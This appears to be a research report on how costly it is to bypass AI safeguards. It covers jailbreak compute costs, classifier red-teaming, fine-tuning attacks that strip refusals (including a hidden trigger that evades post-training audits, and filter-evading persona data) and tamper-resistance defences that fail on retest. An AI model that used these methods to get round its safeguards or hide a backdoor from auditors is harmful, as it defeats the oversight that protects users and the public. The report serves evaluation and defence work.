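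The tests covered ten open models with 8 billion weights or fewer and used three classes of attack on two standard sets of harmful requests, with up to ten queries per request. The template attack inserts the request into prewritten text that disguises it, the rewriting attack uses a second AI model to revise the request after each refusal, and the gradient attack uses the target model's weights to search for a string of text that makes the model less likely to refuse. The table gives some results for the larger set, in trillions of operations per request.

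| Model | Template | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B after training on example answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

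Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the cost of the gradient attack rose 20-fold, but the cost of the template attack rose less than threefold. The template attack had the lowest cost on every model in the table, so an attacker who can choose would use it. By the minimum-cost definition, the largest model is therefore less than three times as robust as the smallest.

The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The extra training made the gradient attack much easier, but it slightly improved robustness because the attack that needs the least compute now needs about 16% more. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the original was harder to break with the rewriting attack on a small compute budget, while the safety-trained version was harder to break on a larger one, much like the invented safeguards A and B.

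Robustness did not always improve as training went on. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after training on example answers, and the later stages roughly halved the compute needed for the most efficient attack. The compute needed also varied by subject. For the safety-trained Qwen model, the template attack took about five times as much compute on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests, so an average over all subjects would hide the weaker areas.

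The ratios are more informative than the absolute times, which were short. A gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or between one and three minutes per request. The other two attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. Even a 20-fold increase in these times would hardly deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test leading hosted models or adaptive attacks, and adaptive attacks would probably have reduced the times further.

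### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Finding a jailbreak can take much longer than using it. Suppose someone spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak for the chemistry assistant, and 400 people share it. That averages six minutes of work per person. Someone else relies on narrow jailbreaks, which take two hours to find and work on only one request each. That person needs 100 hours to get answers to 50 requests, and another two hours for each further request.

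The universal jailbreak is therefore the greater danger, even though it took 20 times as long to find as each narrow one. If a developer reported only the time to the first harmful answer, the assistant with a narrow jailbreak found in two hours would look far worse. Sharing a jailbreak for a hosted model is risky for attackers, because the developer is more likely to notice and patch a method that 400 people use. People who share an altered copy of an open-weight model do not run this risk.

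Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 test requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They estimated that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates assume the attacker first tries each candidate on a few requests and pays for full tests of only the promising ones. An attacker who fully tested every candidate would spend about seven times as much to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5.

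### Why the units do not convert

Researchers measure cost in hours, money, compute, training steps, skill and the risk of being caught. It is fairly easy to convert a number of operations into dollars, given the price and speed of a particular chip, but the result leaves out labor. Timm and colleagues say that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their software, so $58 does not include the work of building it.

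Training step counts are comparable only between similar attacks on similar models, because a step on a large model takes more compute than a step on a small one. Attackers can also sometimes reduce the number of steps by making the model larger, though each step then takes more memory and compute. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can use this method to undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down fine-tuning.

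Skill is even harder to quantify. One experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI built 500 jailbreaks from the same techniques as the random search. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of them were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. An hour of that person's time is clearly worth many hours of a beginner's, but there is no fixed ratio between them. A beginner might never find an attack that requires an idea they don't have.

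Combining everything an attacker needs into one total can hide which requirement stops them. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead sets separate limits on the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of messages in each, and measures how soon the first jailbreak occurs within those limits.

The risk of being caught depends on where the model runs and on who the attacker is. Ten thousand attempts on the hosted chemistry assistant could get a customer banned or reported to the police, but the developer would have no record of the same attempts on a downloaded copy. A student with a career to lose might give up at the first warning, while someone using a stolen account from abroad might see a ban as only a matter of paying for another account.

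## How hard it is to bypass the safeguards of hosted models

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily tested safeguards on any hosted model. They are two filters, one for what users send to Claude and one for what Claude replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that someone without scientific training who wanted to build a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions, and could not tell a good answer from a bad one. A jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next is of little use to them.

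### Training classifiers from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that the harmless categories were essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

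The team turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model with no training in refusal wrote questions covering every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removed any answers that were accidental refusals.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model wrote further attacks.
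4. The team fine-tuned two language models on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text from contractors. One became the input classifier and the other the output classifier.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new training examples without collecting them by hand.

The output classifier checks each reply as it appears on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Its developers trained it by giving every partial reply the label of the complete one. In one version, the training used the highest estimate so far instead of the latest, because the system can't resume a reply after cutting it off.

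### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the prototype to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

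No participant succeeded, though the team estimated from usage logs that they had spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Participants did extract some harmful information, but none got more than six answers about as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

One entry looked like a success until the team found a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error in the surrounding system.

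The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical as a product. The team therefore trained a second set of classifiers, from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block chemical weapons information. These raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. However, the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, and this more practical version faced only automated tests.

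In a later Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had red-teamers attack four systems with refusal rates low enough for customer use. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

The oldest system had separate input and output classifiers, as in the 2025 design. Red-teamers found four attacks that got it to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Nobody had beaten classifiers of this kind in thousands of hours of earlier attempts, but these had been tuned to refuse less, and attackers had learned more about them by then.

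The newer systems assess each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The last of them is also much cheaper to run, because it gets its first warning from a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that Claude produces anyway while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

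An oversensitive probe is acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In December 2025, the team ran this version in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to see what it would have refused.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks answering all eight questions | Customer requests refused | Classifier computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
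| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. If that system were no better than the oldest one, they would have found 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

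The zeros in the table cover only participants in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The team also tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using a standard set of difficult science questions. One lowered its accuracy from 74% to 49% and the other lowered it to 32%, so attackers have reason to keep looking for jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

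Other defences have also held only until someone designed a better attack. STACK, a staged attack, defeated layered filters that had stopped earlier attacks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including classifiers that had withstood human attackers.

### How long AISI's experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) records how many hours its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological weapons. The first system took the experts 10 minutes, because an already public jailbreak still worked. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new method. AISI expects a novice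 would need far longer.

This is the clearest published sign that bypassing safeguards has become harder. But it comes from only two systems, which AISI does not name, in a subject that companies defend unusually well. AISI attributes the progress to companies adding more layers of safeguards, such as Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic and new safety training at OpenAI, and fixing jailbreaks faster once testers report them. By December 2025, AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

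In spring 2026 AISI's red team got past the safeguards of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, and obtained what The Indian Express called "hacking tips" in about six hours. According to OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request about cyberattacks that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the changes worked because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration fault.

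The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI changed before launch. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks that other outside red teams had found. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but it does not show that a new attack would take longer.

The 10-minute and 7-hour figures are for biology, while the 6-hour figure is for cyberattacks, where jailbreaks had often been much easier for AISI to find, so the three do not form one trend. Six hours might mean that OpenAI had brought its cyber safeguards close to the standard of the best biological ones, but without an earlier figure for the same kind of request, nobody can tell how much they had improved.

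OpenAI has since reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader set of jailbreak tests that also covers biology and violence. OpenAI ran these on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use, so the results probably understate how hard the whole system is to bypass. They may also overstate Astra's improvement over earlier OpenAI models, since AI attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. In a separate test, attackers could adjust their approach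 over several messages, and OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra again did better than earlier models. None of these results shows how many hours an expert would need to bypass the safeguards.

AISI's next major test of Astra doesn't show how hard it is to bypass safeguards either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. The successor needed just over five hours. AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, so the test measured only what the models can do under those conditions. Still, a criminal has more reason to spend six hours bypassing a safeguard when the model behind it is capable of this kind of attack.

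### Differences between developers and kinds of misuse

Bypassing safeguards has become harder only for some developers' systems and on some subjects. By late 2025, AISI's experts needed many hours to jailbreak certain new systems, while basic jailbreaks that anyone could find online still worked on others. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much each company spent on building and testing its defences, and to which of its products it chose to protect most strongly.

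The tests by Timm and colleagues show an equally wide gap between models. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Gemini's total comprised 18 of the 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 231 of the 500 that an expert had assembled. All the techniques were already public and, according to FAR.AI, other leading developers already defended against them. Weak results like these therefore have more to do with work a company has left undone than with any limit of the technology.

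An attacker can also take a refused request to another company. For someone who would be equally happy with any of several models, the cost of getting harmful help is the lowest among them:

R = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

If one developer doubles the robustness of the best-defended model, R does not change, which seriously limits what a careful company can achieve alone. But this limit applies only where a less well-defended model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, and the most dangerous help may come only from the most capable systems. AISI argues that strong safeguards on those systems can give governments and companies time to prepare for when the same abilities are cheap and widely available.

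Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that contestants in the competition made 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model failed at least some of the time. Around 3.4% of attempts succeeded, or one in 29, but that rate is a poor guide to how long a determined person would need to bypass any one model's safeguards. Some contestants will have made hundreds of attempts with ideas that never worked, and others will have reused a method that did.

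Protection also varies by subject. Classifiers built to catch questions about biological weapons may do nothing about fraud or hacking, and AISI has generally found jailbreaking easier outside biology. Even within one subject, AISI found gaps, including malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. Some subjects are also harder to defend. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a security engineer may need the same information about a software flaw as a criminal.

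### Robustness and wrongful refusals

Every classifier has a threshold for blocking. If the company behind the chemistry assistant lowers it, the assistant will block more weapons questions but also refuse more students. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming did so at least partly because its threshold was low, so a robustness result means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold.

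Small percentages can add up to many refusals. A service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them at the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, and 500 at the 0.05% of the newest Anthropic system. If ten of the million requests were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier caught all ten, 490 of those 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

These mistakes probably fall on a small group of people. Someone who uses Claude to plan a holiday may never be refused, while a toxicologist may be refused every week. The rate for chemists can therefore be high even when the average over all traffic is low. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although it did nearly as well on jailbreaks as the better of those classifiers.

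Better training can improve both sides of the trade-off. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives these scores for the models' own handling of biology requests, before any classifier acts:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

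Dual-use requests have both peaceful and harmful uses. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 in every column. It gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. Most people would accept that tradeoff when the subject is biological weapons, but they might not when mistakes do less harm.

OpenAI tries to adjust its safeguards against cyberattacks to the user. It gives vetted security professionals a less restricted service and sets Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Even so, it warned before launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security.

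### What happens after the first bypass

A jailbreak of a hosted model is useful only until the developer fixes the weakness or bans the account. OpenAI writes that it worries less about a single harmful answer on biology than about persistent use, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems come up. It relies on refusals, blocked replies and bans together to make that repeated help hard to get.

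A rough calculation shows why the response can matter more than the time to the first success. Let F be the hours needed to find a jailbreak, L the hours for which it works before a patch, and r the number of harmful requests it gets answered per hour of use. An attacker who keeps finding new jailbreaks obtains, on average:

harmful answers per hour of effort = rL / (F + L)

Suppose F is 7 hours for the chemistry assistant and r is 10. If the company takes 160 working hours to notice and patch each jailbreak, the attacker gets about 9.6 answers per hour. Making jailbreaks twice as hard to find would only reduce this to 9.2. If the company instead noticed and patched each jailbreak within an hour, the rate would fall to 1.25.

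Account bans make vulnerabilities harder to find. Red-teamers sent about 198,000 queries to the newest Anthropic system before finding one high-risk vulnerability. A criminal whose accounts each lasted 100 queries would have needed nearly 2,000 accounts to do the same. Bans hinder automated attacks most, because these tend to need many queries.

These measures work less well against some attackers. Someone who needs only one answer has it before anyone can respond. A patient attacker could prepare a list of questions and ask them all in the first hour. Others might spread the work over several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious, a danger OpenAI includes in its planning for Astra. A second jailbreak may also take less time to find than the first if a small change to the old method gets around the patch.

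A jailbreak that fools the classifiers may also go unnoticed if developers rely on the same classifiers to alert them. Developers can reduce this risk with slower checks that look at an account's whole history. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to human staff, who can restrict or ban them. Such checks come too late to stop a jailbreak's first answers, but they could prevent later ones.

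A short test reveals very little of this. Red-teamers usually attack with the developer's permission, so they need not fear a ban and can send as many queries as they like. If they use a fresh account, they also face the ordinary threshold for refusals, not the stricter one that OpenAI applies to customers it distrusts. Both conditions make the system look weaker than a real attacker would find it. On the other hand, a test that ends before launch cannot show whether staff will still respond to overnight alerts six months later.

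Some of these gaps shrink when testers work with a developer for longer. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. Testers who keep working with a developer can retry old jailbreaks after each fix and see whether new ones take longer to find.

Outsiders still largely have to trust developers on how quickly they respond to jailbreaks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI mentions a 24-hour rapid-response programme for new jailbreaks but gives no figures for how quickly it acts. An outside tester could measure this by using a working jailbreak from ordinary accounts, without warning the response staff, and counting the harmful answers it yields before a ban or patch stops it.

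## Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Refusal training is the main safeguard left once someone has downloaded a model, and it proved easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. They fine-tuned both models on small sets of harmful requests paired with answers that complied, then gave each model 330 different harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

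Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50% in five updates to the weights, and 50 examples raised it to 80%. The companies that built the models had used thousands or millions of examples to make them safe.

The team also fine-tuned the models on popular public datasets that contain nothing deliberately harmful, to measure how much this accidentally weakened the safeguards. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of questions about images.

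| Model and dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safeguards weakened much less than they did with harmful examples, but a company would not expect them to weaken at all. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, on both models and with every dataset. A university department that fine-tuned the chemistry assistant and then checked only its weapons refusals could therefore miss the worst of the damage. Larger adjustments at each training step generally weakened safeguards more, so careful training settings help.

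### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Ten examples were too few to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the answers to hundreds of unrelated requests. The model had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples changed only whether it would use that knowledge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

A chat model complies with almost everything people ask, and refusing is an exception that it learns late, from comparatively few examples. An attacker removes the exception by pushing the model back towards what it does the rest of the time. That probably explains why training a model to comply with a few harmful requests so easily makes it comply with others. Knowledge of chemistry, by contrast, comes from a vast amount of text and supports many harmless answers as well as harmful ones. Enough bad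 training can ruin a model's chemistry, but removing only the dangerous part is hard.

This helps attackers, who want to remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. Developers who try to protect an open-weight model have a harder job, because they must either make a shallow change permanent or make a deep change that affects only what they target.

### Fine-tuning services for hosted models

By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Customers upload training examples, and the company trains the model on its own servers. Stanford HAI argues that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

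The company can intervene at three points, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues found weaknesses at each. The first is before training, when it can screen the examples. OpenAI's general content filter flagged only 17 of 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers to them, and the screening in its fine-tuning service stopped none. GPT-4 recognised all 100 as harmful, so better screening was possible. But the team also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to adopt an obedient persona. Neither GPT-4 nor any filter flagged them, yet training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3%.

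The company can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 500 safety examples reduced it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. The safety examples helped in every case but never restored the original model's safety.

Finally, the company can test the model after training and refuse to release it to the customer if it has become harmful. The team evaded this check by training a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary requests and 63.3% on requests with the trigger, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed it.

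These results all come from OpenAI's service in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and the current service may well catch the same attacks. A hosting company can also keep using its classifiers with a customer's fine-tuned model and withdraw the model later.

### TamperBench

Researchers used to test their tampering defences using different attacks, models and measures, which made the results hard to compare. In their review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues observed that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of updates, while independent red teams find that they resist only several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained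 to resist attacks.

The test covers nine kinds of tampering:

- Two use harmless data, to represent accidental erosion. One fine-tunes all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights.
- Three use openly harmful data. They comprise the same two methods of training and a version in other languages.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with the techniques of a jailbreak.
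- One alters the model's internal activity while it is running and leaves the weights alone.

For each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The team reported the most harmful result among trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. For example, a model that scored 50% before tampering had to score at least 45% afterwards.

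All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most harmful to each. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence scored 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but the other methods that used harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so an attacker who chose one of them instead would lose little. Altering the models' internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on the larger ones.

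The cap on lost capability matters because the grader does not check whether an answer is correct. When the team removed the cap and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. A test without a cap would count an attack as successful even if it damaged the model this badly.

The exact cap is a judgement. Raising it to 20% increased harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models, so the headline figures understate the options open to an attacker who can tolerate a less capable model. A general exam can also miss the loss of a particular skill. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores on four other tests, including mathematics and coding, fell that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

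Training a model to be more useful can also make it more dangerous after tampering. In the Llama family, Meta's instruction-trained models usually ended up more harmful than their base models. Both refused about equally often after the attack, but the instruction-trained models gave better answers. The Qwen3 family showed the opposite pattern, with Qwen3-4B averaging a harmfulness score of 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model.

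Larger models did not resist fine-tuning better. In a smaller set of trials with 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86.

Hossain and colleagues also confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals in models newer than those of 2023. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The first figure probably overstates what an ordinary company would see, because the researchers searched for the most harmful settings even when the data were harmless.

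All these results concern models that can produce dangerous information but were trained to refuse. The tests do not cover models whose developers left the dangerous material out of the training data.

### Four ways of training a model to resist removal

Developers who want safeguards to last must build the protection into the weights before release. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen such methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found that they fall into four families. Each family has its own loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

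All four start from the same alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c. The safety loss, L_s, is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and the capability loss, L_c, is high when it does ordinary tasks badly. The harmful loss, L_h, used earlier to define hitting time, measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers. An attacker tries to reduce L_h.

The first family aims for stability under small changes:

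L₁(θ) = max { L_align(θ + δ) : δ ∈ Δ } + λL_c(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a small change to the weights or the internal activity, Δ is the set of changes that the developer considers, and λ sets how much the second term counts. During training, the developer looks for the small change that does the most damage and teaches the model to stay safe and useful despite it. If this works, every model close to the released one also refuses. The Vaccine method applies the change to the internal activity, while VAA applies it to the weights and puts extra emphasis on the safety examples on which the model is doing worst.

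The second family tries to remove harmful information from a finished model:

L₂(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss, so the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers. R_purge penalizes any useful structure in the model's internal activity when it reads harmful text, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. RepNoise, for instance, pushes that activity towards random noise. The aim is to leave no such structure for an attacker's training to use.

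In the third family, the developer plays the attacker:

L₃(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

SimAttack is a short simulated attack, and θ′ is the weights it produces. R penalises whatever the developer does not want in the attacked model. Booster, for example, penalises a fall in harmful loss after one simulated step. CTRAP instead penalises an attacked model that still works. It trains the model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word after one harmful fine-tuning step.

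The fourth family ties harmful learning to loss of general capability without simulating an attack:

L₄(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

L_couple is low when any update that makes the model more harmful also makes it less capable. SEAM creates this link by training the model so that becoming more harmful and becoming more capable require opposite changes to its weights. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on unrelated subjects. If an attacker undoes this habit, the model's ability to follow instructions is meant to suffer too.

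Methods that ruin the model when it is attacked could also hurt innocent customers. A chemistry company's routine fine-tuning, for example, might trigger the damage if its data overlap with the subjects the defence covers. A more basic limitation of all fifteen methods is that each is designed to stop a particular attacker, who makes small changes or trains briefly, while a real attacker can see the released weights before deciding what to do.

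### Tamper-resistant training, step by step

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known method that simulates an attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to suppress knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training works as follows:

1. The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge by training the model's internal activity on such text towards random patterns. This initial safeguard doesn't have to withstand tampering.
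2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 updates to bring the knowledge back.
3. At several points along this attack, the developer measures how far it has succeeded, using a separate batch of dangerous text.
4. The developer works out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have succeeded less. An exact calculation would be too expensive, so TAR treats the changes made by the attack as fixed.
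5. The developer combines this with a second change that preserves the model's performance on ordinary text.
6. The developer applies the combined change to the original weights and repeats the process from step 2, 750 times in all.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss from step 3, L_retain measures the loss of ordinary performance, and the two values of λ weight these losses.

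The choice of L_TR was crucial. The team first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the model learned to produce enormous errors during the first few updates of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The team then trained for high entropy instead, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions of the next word as evenly as it could. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker through all 64 updates.

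The team tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. The dangerous-knowledge scores below come from multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score 25%.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Dangerous knowledge, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Dangerous knowledge, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
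| Other subjects, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Four other ways of suppressing biological knowledge did far worse, with scores of 61% to 66% after attack. But TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Giving the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of the weight in the biology version brought the score on other subjects back up to 62.5%, but raised the score on dangerous knowledge after attack to 39.9%.

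TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded on about 62% to 64% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

One of the team's own experiments shows how much TAR depends on anticipating the attack. A certain two-stage attack brought the biology score back to 58.7% when the simulations had not included it. Once the team added it, the score after the same attack was only 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness before release, but this provides little assurance against attacks that nobody thought to simulate.

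### Repeating the original tests

Two of these defences, RepNoise and TAR, looked much weaker when other researchers retested them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the released models, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers had said the defences could resist.

The researchers first repeated the original attacks with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples. The software for the original RepNoise tests had kept the order fixed, so every run gave the same result. When the researchers shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful run at two of the three learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had originally failed or only partly succeeded. In the most successful of five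 runs, each attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to the original model's score.

The best run is the one to look at, because an attacker can discard failed runs. If an attack has a one in five chance of working, someone who tries it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

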